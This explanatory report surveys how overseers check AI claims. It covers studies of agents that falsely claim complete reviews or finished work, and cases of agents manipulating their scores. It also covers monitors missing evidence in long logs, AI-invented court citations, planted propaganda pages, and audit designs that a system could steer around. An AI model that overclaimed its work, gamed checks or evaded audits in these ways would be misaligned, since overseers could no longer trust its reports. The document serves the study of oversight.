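In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether a better evaluator could make up for not seeing the result. Their agent edited a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. After each edit, an evaluator accepted the change or undid it. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated signups from features such as page length and the number of steps.

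The researchers compared three evaluators, each in three runs of six rounds. The first accepted whatever the agent called an improvement. The second was an AI judge, a stronger model than the agent, which read the complete pages, the changes and its own past verdicts, but never saw the simulator's results. The third accepted a change only if simulated signups rose, and the agent received the figures after each round.

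They then repeated the experiment with a task whose success was visible in the website itself. The agent had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that were no improvement, signup task | Accepted changes that were no improvement, visible task | Final signups (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 50% | 77 |
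| AI judge | 44% | 0% | 87 |
| Outside measure | 0% | 0% | 113 |

The outside measure's zeros are true by definition, because it accepted only measured improvements. The judge's error rates are more informative. On the signup task, the judge accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 37.5% of those that did, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.61. On the visible task, it made no mistakes. The outside measure's lead in final signups does not seem to come from telling the agent the figures, because signups still averaged 110 in three further runs that withheld them.

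The judge succeeded on the visible task, which suggests that a monitor can rely on reading the work when the work contains everything that determines success. If the judge had failed that task too, poor judgment could have explained both results. The agent's report was unreliable on both tasks because the agent called its changes improvements even after it had met all five requirements.

One run shows why reading was not enough for the signup task. In the first three rounds, the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and signups rose from 33 to 104. It then added customer quotations and other standard marketing features, which it also described as improvements, and signups fell to 91. Nothing on the pages showed that these later changes would lower signups.

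The two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in how visible their results are, since counting words is easier than predicting how customers will behave. The simulator's rules were also invented, so a judge who knew a lot about real customers could still have been wrong about the simulated ones. A harder task with a visible result would make the test stronger, as would more than three runs per evaluator.

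An outside measure can also miss what matters. When the agent removed a step that verified email addresses, the judge objected that this would only add unverified signups. The simulator counted the change as a gain of seven, but a business that wanted real customers might have agreed with the judge.

### Claims about what the agent did

The log can be better evidence than the system state for a claim such as "I reviewed every file", because reading a file usually doesn't change it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of billing software. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. All the files for each task would have fitted into the model's working memory at once.

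In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in only 19.6% did it admit the gap. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent misled the reader, by a false claim or by silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents required to delegate parts of the work to other agents opened more files, but were no more candid when their reviews were still incomplete.

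The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

A program can find unopened files by comparing the log with a list of files, so this check needs an AI judge only to interpret what the report claims. But the check is lenient, because 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines. The rates may be higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose large collections of files after smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

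*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. This second set may underrepresent subtler errors, because users cannot challenge errors they don't notice.

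Many of the retracted claims came with real evidence for something else. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user's request was unfinished. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. A monitor that looked only for passing tests would have approved all three reports.

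Yang and colleagues also built a detector that splits a report into claims and checks each one against the log for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims and passed 98% of faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.92. When the researchers simply asked the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims, its balanced accuracy was 0.78, mainly because it caught only 60% of them.

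These results are far better than those of Advani's judges, but the tests differ. GPT-6 Astra is a newer model, and checking one claim at a time may be easier than judging a whole run. Yang and colleagues also based the correct answers on the logs and excluded claims that the logs could not settle, so the detector's score measures only how well it reads a log and can't be used to estimate how often logs contain the truth.

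### Finding the evidence in a long log

A monitor that has the evidence it needs may still overlook it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to a decision the agent made on its own. They cut off each log just before the objection and asked eight models to identify a decision the user should check. In one case, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

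Depending on the model, the monitors cited at least one of the relevant log entries in 34% to 55% of sessions. Longer logs made this harder, and for three of the models the average rate fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

In two other tests, monitors searched a program's code for behaviour that its instructions did not mention or that contradicted them. The researchers traced the failures of three models and found that 69% to 81% occurred when the relevant code was already in view, so better search would not have prevented those failures.

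The researchers also tried organising the evidence so that each request appeared with the actions and replies that followed it. This helped the monitors find relevant entries in most cases, and helped three models distinguish 50 sessions containing a decision worth raising from 50 without one.

| Monitor | Caught, original log | False alarms, original log | Caught, organised log | False alarms, organised log |
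|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

With the original logs, balanced accuracy was only 0.51 to 0.55. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 90% of the important decisions by flagging nearly every session. Organising the logs raised the best score to 0.69, for GLM-5.3. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the benchmark treats the decision that one user objected to as the correct answer. Choosing which decisions matter is harder than checking a specific claim, which may be why Yang and colleagues' detector did much better with logs from the same collection of sessions.

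Giving a monitor more evidence does not always help. Kezendirane added a summary of how each action had changed the system, which should have made it easier to tell when an agent had manipulated its score. With the summary, a small monitor raised more false alarms and a stronger one caught fewer cases of manipulation, although the study included few. A program with two fixed rules caught every case of the kinds it was written for, with almost no false alarms, but it had no rule for any other kind of manipulation.

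## Cases from practice: court filings, breaking news and planted web pages

A court filing, unlike an AI agent's report, comes with no log of how it was written. But the court decisions it cites should be on record, so a judge or an opposing lawyer can usually check quickly whether they exist. Lawyers and litigants have still filed many citations that AI systems invented, because an invented citation looks like a real one.

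### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered copies. The lawyers then filed texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Castel could see faults in one of these by reading it, and called its legal analysis "gibberish". The bare citation in the brief had given no sign that the decision was fake. In June 2023 he penalised both lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

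Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about AI-invented material. In late November 2026, it listed 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a legal software company, found that about two-thirds of the cases in October were American, but Charlotin says American court records are also easier to get.

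New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), published on December 29, the database's total was 712. Subtracting all the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944, which suggests that Charlotin added more than 200 older cases after the year ended. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

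The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in published judgments from England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists many more cases, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

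Searching the internet does not help if the search itself produces a made-up source. In November 2026, the *Guardian* reported that a senior Crown prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. According to the extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". Looking for the case in a law report would have exposed the error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which specialist legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

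None of these counts is an error rate. Charlotin's database contains only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. Its 2,334 decisions imply about 4,700 filings with invented material if courts notice half of them, and about 47,000 if they notice one in twenty. Nobody knows which is closer, or how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases "all things considered", although he has developed a tool for detecting them.

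The database is also a poor guide to which errors are most common, because a court can quickly establish that a case doesn't exist but takes longer to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. Hicks warns that AI mistakes also include arguments that quietly harm the client, and checking that every cited case exists would not catch those.

### Invented references in research papers

Research papers allow better estimates, because an auditor can check every paper in a collection instead of waiting for somebody to complain. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. The software flagged references it could not find on the web or in scholarly databases, and GPTZero's staff checked each one. They found 100 invented references in 53 of the papers, about 1%. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper,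 according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) used a similar method on 17,842 papers from conferences on language technology and found 295 with invented references. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

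Reviewers can easily miss these references because academic citations follow a rigid template. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that a language model fills the template with surnames, conferences and technical terms that often occur together in a field. A reader who knows the cited work well has a better chance of spotting the problem, but few references have such a reader. *Nature* (2026) describes how a researcher named Cabanac found a citation of his own work that listed *Nature* as the journal. The title resembled that of a preprint, a paper posted without peer review, which he had never formally published, and he immediately suspected AI.

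Two much larger audits disagree about the scale of the problem. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They measured how much the share of references with no match in scholarly databases had risen since before ChatGPT, and attributed the increase to AI. From data up to August, they projected 146,932 invented references for 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues used AI to identify individual fakes in biomedical papers. They found 4,406 among 97.1 million references, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

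Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone in PubMed Central, a large biomedical archive. That is nearly twice as many as Topaz's group found in several years of similar literature. Topaz's group may have missed many fakes because it counted only references it could verify. Zhao and colleagues may have counted some ordinary errors as inventions, if such errors became more common for other reasons. Both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024, so the trend is much more certain than the total.

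Existing safeguards removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% got past the moderators of arXiv, a major preprint site, though checking references is not part of the moderators' job. Among 2,241 biology preprints with suspect references that later appeared in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published version. When Topaz's group did its audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

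Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Topaz audit "simplistic" because it treats a fake reference in a passing remark the same as one that supports the main finding. He considers inaccurate or biased citations of real papers a bigger problem than fake references, and much harder to detect.

### When the check on references goes wrong

An external check can also raise false alarms. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be found. In November he revised the figure to 0.14%. He explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) that his software had misread text extracted from PDF files, for example by treating neighbouring words as part of a paper's identifier. He could trace 731 of the 939 supposed fakes to the survey papers' reference lists.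 None of those 731 was invented, and 652 led to the work cited.

For the second audit, İlter read the papers' source files and checked doubtful references by hand, with help from an AI assistant. He found 13 invented references among 9,012, and 11 of them were in two papers. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications. One of these gave the correct identifier of a real AI paper, "Self-Refine", but added "with GPT-4" to the title and listed invented authors. A program that only tested whether the identifier worked would have accepted it. An automated comparison of author names exposed only two of the nine.

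A careful reader might have questioned some of the 13 references without looking anything up, such as one that credited a paper to "The AI Guy". But most had ordinary names and titles, so the overseer would have needed to open the real publication and compare every part of the reference with it.

### True news that chatbots rejected

Early on January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, *Wired* asked the free default versions of four AI services why this had happened. Briefly's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolas Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Google's Gemini acknowledged the attack and gave both governments' explanations.

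According to a copy of *Wired*'s article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first replied that no such invasion or capture had happened as of January 2025, when its training data ended. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus recounts that ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and suggested that the user might have been confused by sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. The fourth service, Perplexity, told the user that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Both services treated a gap in their information as evidence that the event had not happened.

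A model whose training data ended in 2024 would have no record of the capture whether or not it took place, so the missing record isn't evidence either way. The model could reasonably think such an event unlikely in any given week, but it had no grounds for flatly denying that it had happened.

Two days later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the software had probably failed to start a search the first time. Perplexity's spokesperson explained its error differently, saying that the company's system had marked the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it. In effect, this internal check made an external check less likely.

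*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with old training data. The Tow Center called them a product defect, because the companies advertise live search. The Tow Center's view is more convincing, since Gemini and Claude answered correctly that morning. But one question put to four services doesn't show how often any of them denies real events.

Showing a model evidence may not help if the model cannot check where the evidence came from. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release.

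1. Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It replied that he was trying to trick it.
2. He showed it news articles and images from 2025. It accused him of having made them with AI, and explained what the "dead giveaways" were in genuine Wikipedia entries, as he reported in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.
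3. Once the model could go online, it accepted the date and apologised. It described itself as suffering from "temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

Some caution was reasonable because Karpathy could have forged the articles, but "I cannot confirm this" would have been enough. Companies release models months after the training data ends, so a later year was to be expected. Gemini also reported signs of forgery in genuine pages, much as Kumar and colleagues' judges raised false alarms when they did not have the source.

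Other models also seem to answer without accounting for their knowledge cutoff. In Chinese fact-checking tests, *CANDY* (2025) found that models' responses acknowledged the cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. Yi-large's responses did so more than 95% of the time, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

### Web pages written to influence chatbots

Searching the web gives a chatbot recent news but also exposes it to anyone who publishes false stories. Some publishers openly say they want to influence AI answers. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who moved to Moscow, said at a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to The Daily Declaration (2025). He had earlier created a network of websites posing as local news outlets, 167 of them according to the Business & Human Rights Resource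 Centre.

NewsGuard, the company whose ratings Aslett and colleagues used in their search experiments, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat such stories. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over that year as they gained access to live web results, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If every other response corrected the false claim, as in NewsGuard's audit of June 2025, the share of corrections rose from 51% to 65%.

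| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots answered 100% of prompts, up from 69%, while the share of their answers that were false rose from 26% to 35%. Correct answers therefore also became more common as a share of all prompts. Whether this is a loss depends on how an overseer weighs a false answer against no answer. The audit cannot show that web search caused the change, because the chatbots and the false claims differed between the two years.

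The figures for individual chatbots are less reliable. In August 2025 they ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard's June audit had 30 responses from each of 11 chatbots, and in a sample of that size 10% is three false answers.

Later audits gave similar averages. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. In July, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference mainly to the sources available in each language.

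NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than search engines did. NPR counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries shown above search results failed more often than the links did.

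Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. NPR did count muddled answers as failures, so its failure rate is higher than the share of answers that were entirely wrong. The rarity of the questions matters less to an overseer, who is most likely to look up claims already in dispute. More seriously, neither NPR nor NewsGuard asked the same chatbots the same questions with search switched off, so their results show how often chatbots with search are misled, but not whether they would have done better without it.

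There is some evidence that the sources themselves cause errors. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found more errors on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. People showed a similar pattern in Aslett and colleagues' experiments. Publishing a correction helps only partly. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several chatbots before and after it wrote about the claims.

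However, counting bad citations can exaggerate the problem. In a study covered by News Times (2026), four chatbots cited state-controlled sources in 35% of answers about foreign policy, but a chatbot can cite such a source to warn about it. When NPR asked about a petition in Taiwan, for example, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. The chatbot study's headline 90% failure rate for election answers combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

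### Citations that few people open

A chatbot can also cite a reliable page for something the page does not contain. According to NPR, research at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Only a small fraction of these involved fabrication, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that a summary sometimes draws on several pages.

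Readers could discover many of these gaps by opening the links, but few do. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed them an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on about 1% of visits. Google disputed the finding, arguing that the searches were not representative. Some readers might check an answer another way, or not care enough to check. But even if the rate were ten times as high, most readers would not learn whether a citation supports the claim. Citations could still discourage errors if developers expected somebody to open them.

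### Tracing copies to their origin

Several links may all lead back to one source. NPR asked Meta's chatbot whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. The chatbot answered that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. Somebody had made a video that imitated its branding, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. By Goldman's test, all the copies counted as one source, the forged video, even though a reader who counted websites would have found plenty of agreement.

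Copies can also introduce new errors. Many imitations of *Wired*'s article about Maduro soon appeared. AI-Radar credited the news to the *New York Times* and said that Meta, rather than OpenAI, makes ChatGPT. *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) retold the test but called the attack on Venezuela a "fictional crisis". Anyone who found only that page would think ChatGPT had been right. The Tow Center put the question to ChatGPT again two days later, so its test was separate evidence about the chatbot.

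A checker who finds several pages that agree can work out how many sources there really are:

1. Look for whom each page credits, and follow those credits back to the earliest page.
2. If a page credits nobody, compare its wording, figures and mistakes with the others. An unusual mistake that several pages share suggests copying.
3. Find the original on its publisher's own website and confirm that it contains the claim. For the story about the soldiers, this would mean searching *Le Point*'s website.
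4. Find out how the original author knew. Two reports count separately only if their authors learned the fact in different ways, for example from a witness and from an official record.

Copied citations can also defeat professional audits. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference missing from both of their main databases if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. This rule accepts real but obscure works, but it would also accept an invented title that enough later authors had copied from one another's reference lists.

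## Options for an overseer who has no trusted source

Tracing a claim to its origin works only if the overseer can reach the origin and trust what is there. This fails when the overseer is offline or when somebody may have tampered with their search results. The overseer can still decline to judge some claims, save documents in advance, audit a sample of claims later, or change what the AI system has to submit. They may also decide to use a doubtful source rather than none.

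### Abstaining when unsure

The AI judge that Badshah and colleagues built keeps its error rate under a chosen limit by refusing to rule on some claims. It handles each question and proposed answer as follows:

1. The judge says from memory whether the answer is correct. Software reads the probability *p* that the judge gave to "True" and computes an uncertainty score, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). The score is highest when *p* is 0.5 and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.
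2. If the score is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise, the software searches the web for the question and shows the judge extracts from the top three results. The judge gives a new verdict, which stands if its uncertainty is below a second threshold.
4. If the judge is still too unsure, it abstains.

The researchers set the thresholds using 1,000 questions from each dataset, already knowing whether each proposed answer was right. They tried every pair of thresholds and kept the pair that produced the most verdicts within the error limit. The table shows coverage with an error limit of 20%.

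| Judge and questions | Memory only | Memory and search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, questions people typed into Google | 7% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, questions that combine several facts | 5% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B, trivia questions | 87% | 100% |

Only the middle column applies to an overseer with no source. Abstaining loses such an overseer few verdicts on easy questions but leaves almost none on hard ones. A 20% limit is also loose. At 10%, even the Qwen3-8B judge with search gave verdicts on only 2% of the Google questions.

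Some of the gain from searching may not come from the search results. When Badshah and colleagues ran step 3 with the space for results left empty, coverage on the questions combining several facts was still 57%. They credit the retrieved evidence for the gain, noting that asking the judge to review its own verdict raised coverage only to 7%, but that doesn't explain the 57%. Perhaps a judge given an empty space for evidence rejects most answers, which works well if most of them are wrong.

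The error limit would not reveal such a habit, because it combines wrong rejections with wrong acceptances. A judge that made 90 correct rejections and 10 wrong acceptances would have an error rate of 10%, even though every claim it accepted was false. An overseer who mainly fears accepting false claims should set a separate error limit for accepted claims.

### How many labelled examples a limit requires

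Suppose an overseer wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of a judge's verdicts are wrong. If 5% were wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* randomly chosen verdicts would be 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at *n* = 59:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The overseer therefore needs 59 verdicts without an error. A single error raises the number to 93, and an error limit of 1% would take 299 verdicts with no errors. Only claims on which the judge gives a verdict count towards these totals, so if coverage is 7%, somebody has to label about 840 claims to obtain 59 verdicts.

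The calculation assumes that the overseer chose the thresholds beforehand, but Badshah and colleagues picked the best of many pairs, which may have done well partly by luck. When they applied a strict correction for this, coverage on the Google questions fell from 82% to 5%. They consider the correction much too harsh, because neighbouring thresholds produce nearly identical verdicts and average error rates in their tests stayed within the limit without it. Wang and colleagues, whose system also searches only when unsure, chose their thresholds by looking at the distribution of scores, so their system has no guaranteed limit on its error rate.

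### When the claims change

The limit holds only for claims like the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues advise recalibrating whenever the task, the judge or the model being judged changes, so each new model needs a new set of externally checked answers. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) offers a partial remedy that uses a classifier to identify which group an item belongs to. This can help when the mix of topics changes, but not when the labelled examples include no claims of the kind being checked.

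A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models to produce a shortlist of answers that included the right one 90% of the time. When they showed the models an invented conversation in which other AI models all gave the same wrong answer, the shortlists included the right answer only 74% of the time. A claimant could similarly influence the judge by writing a long argument for its answer.

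Training a claimant against the judge makes this worse, because it rewards false claims that the judge confidently accepts. The error rate then rises, but the overseer would not see this in the judge's uncertainty scores or coverage.

### An archive collected in advance

An overseer who expects to lose access to reliable sources can save documents beforehand. The archive can be large. *RAVine* (2025), a test of AI search systems, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 10,960,555 pages. If the overseer stores the archive where the AI system can't alter it, nobody can plant a page in it after the collection date. An archive also works offline and keeps confidential queries private. But it may include pages that somebody planted earlier, and an AI system that can identify gaps in the archive can make false claims about the missing subjects.

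Archives also go out of date. One saved in December 2025 would contain nothing about the capture of Maduro a month later, and an overseer using it could repeat ChatGPT's mistake of treating that gap as evidence against the event. *Still Fresh?* (2026) found that a later copy of the relevant code and documentation still supported answers to 202 of 203 technical questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an old archive could answer new questions. The paper also warns that other material, such as Wikipedia, may change more.

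Live search results can change a lot even when the facts do not. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches on two datasets after about three months and compared the top three pages. The average overlap, measured as the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either, was 0.47 for one dataset and 0.40 for the other; two shared pages out of three would score 0.5. The judge's error rates still stayed within their limits, and coverage changed by no more than 6 percentage points. For questions with settled answers, the new pages were apparently about as useful as the old ones. However, nobody was trying to manipulate these results, so an overseer facing an adversary can't count on the same stability.

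Overseers who can search today should save what they find. *LongSearchEval* (2026) warns that pages an agent has cited may later change, redirect, disappear or become blocked. *VistaHop* (2026) records the search provider, time, queries and ranked results. With such a record, a later auditor can tell whether a claim was false when the AI system made it or became outdated afterward.

### Random audits after the fact

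An overseer who can't check claims now may be able to check some later, once they are back online or an expert is free. Suppose an AI system makes 60 false claims among any number of true ones, and the overseer gives every claim a 5% chance of a later audit with full sources. The chance of auditing none of the false claims is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the audits catch at least one about 95% of the time.

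Random audits are a good way to discover that a system makes false claims, but they would catch only three of the 60 on average, and they would miss a single disastrous claim 95% of the time. They also let the overseer estimate the system's error rate. By the same arithmetic as before, 59 random audits that find no false claims give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the system's claims are false.

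Audits can improve claims that nobody audits if the system has something to lose. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, set out the condition. Let *V* be the gain from a false claim that succeeds, *L* the loss from one that fails, and *d* the chance of detection. Leaving aside the cost of writing the claims, a false claim doesn't pay if

*d*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*

To deter false claims, the loss from being caught must be at least 19 times the gain from going undetected if the chance of detection is 5%, or at least four times if the chance is 20%. For an AI system in training, the gains and losses are rewards, so audits change its behaviour only if developers feed the results back into training.

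Heavier penalties for errors may not be a substitute for more audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor that gains reward for each error it catches and loses some for each audit. Heavier penalties make the audited system more accurate, so the auditor has less reason to look, and errors then become advantageous to the system again. At equilibrium in the paper's simplest model, the system's accuracy depends on how much the auditor gains per catch and loses per audit, but not on the penalty for errors. An overseer can avoid this cycle by fixing the audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when audits find nothing.

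The AI system must also be unable to steer audits away from its false claims. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), models reported how much each part of a question influenced their answer, and an auditor tested some of those reports. When the auditor mostly tested the parts a model called important, a simulated agent that maximised its score reported 37% of the parts as having no influence. Reserving 10% of the audits for parts chosen regardless of the reports made about 98% of the agent's reports truthful. Real language models also under-reported when the researchers showed them the payoffs, though much less when they had to work out the payoffs from the rules. An overseer who audits only the claims a system marks as uncertain would similarly reward it for sounding sure.

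*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes random audits of the material behind published research. Because the selection would be random, a laboratory could not avoid scrutiny by presenting its strongest claims as minor ones. The proposal also makes undisclosed changes to the material detectable, since a laboratory could otherwise repair its evidence before the audit.

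The main drawback of auditing later is the harm done in the meantime. If a system makes 1,000 claims a day, 2% of them false, and audit results take 30 days, it makes 600 false claims before the first result arrives. An overseer can correct a mistaken book renewal afterwards, but can't recover deleted data that had no backup. Irreversible actions therefore need a check before they happen. Audits also won't deter a system from making a false claim if it gains more from the claim than any later penalty could take away.

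### Claims in a form that someone can check

"Opened on 3 March 1962, council minutes, page 4" is easier to audit than "opened in the early sixties". An overseer can require this precision by making the AI system give a date, a document and a page number for each claim. Software can check quotations and formal proofs immediately, but most other details only speed up a later check.

Bańka and Chudziak tested such a requirement with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. When the trader attached checkable statements, such as that the risk was within the limit, the risk manager approved over 96% of borderline but acceptable deals. Without the statements, it approved at most about 9%. The gap arose partly because the researchers had instructed the risk manager to reject unclear proposals that had no statements attached.

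The researchers also argue that the threat of random checks kept the trader honest, but their evidence for this is weak. With ordinary incentives, fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the rules even without audits, although the researchers report more deception without audits when cheating was more rewarding. When each audit checked all four statements, 26% of audits failed, but none failed when each checked one statement at random. If the statements had been equally accurate in both cases, at least 6% of the single checks should have failed. Deterrence doesn't explain the difference, since checking one statement should deter less than checking all four.

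A system can also meet the requirement with precise claims that don't answer the question. "The council minutes of March 1962 mention the library" could be true and easy to check without showing that the library opened then.

### Questioning separate copies of a model

An overseer with no documents can ask several fresh copies of a model the same question without showing them each other's answers. This exposes errors that vary between answers, but not mistakes the model learned in training. It also works less well than questioning human suspects separately, because copies of a model tend to make up similar details, so their false answers may match without coordination.

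In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, then separated errors the model repeated every time from errors that varied. A method that looks for disagreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so this method may miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

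Answers can agree strongly and still often be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to difficult four-option science questions. When at least 80% of the answers in a set agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

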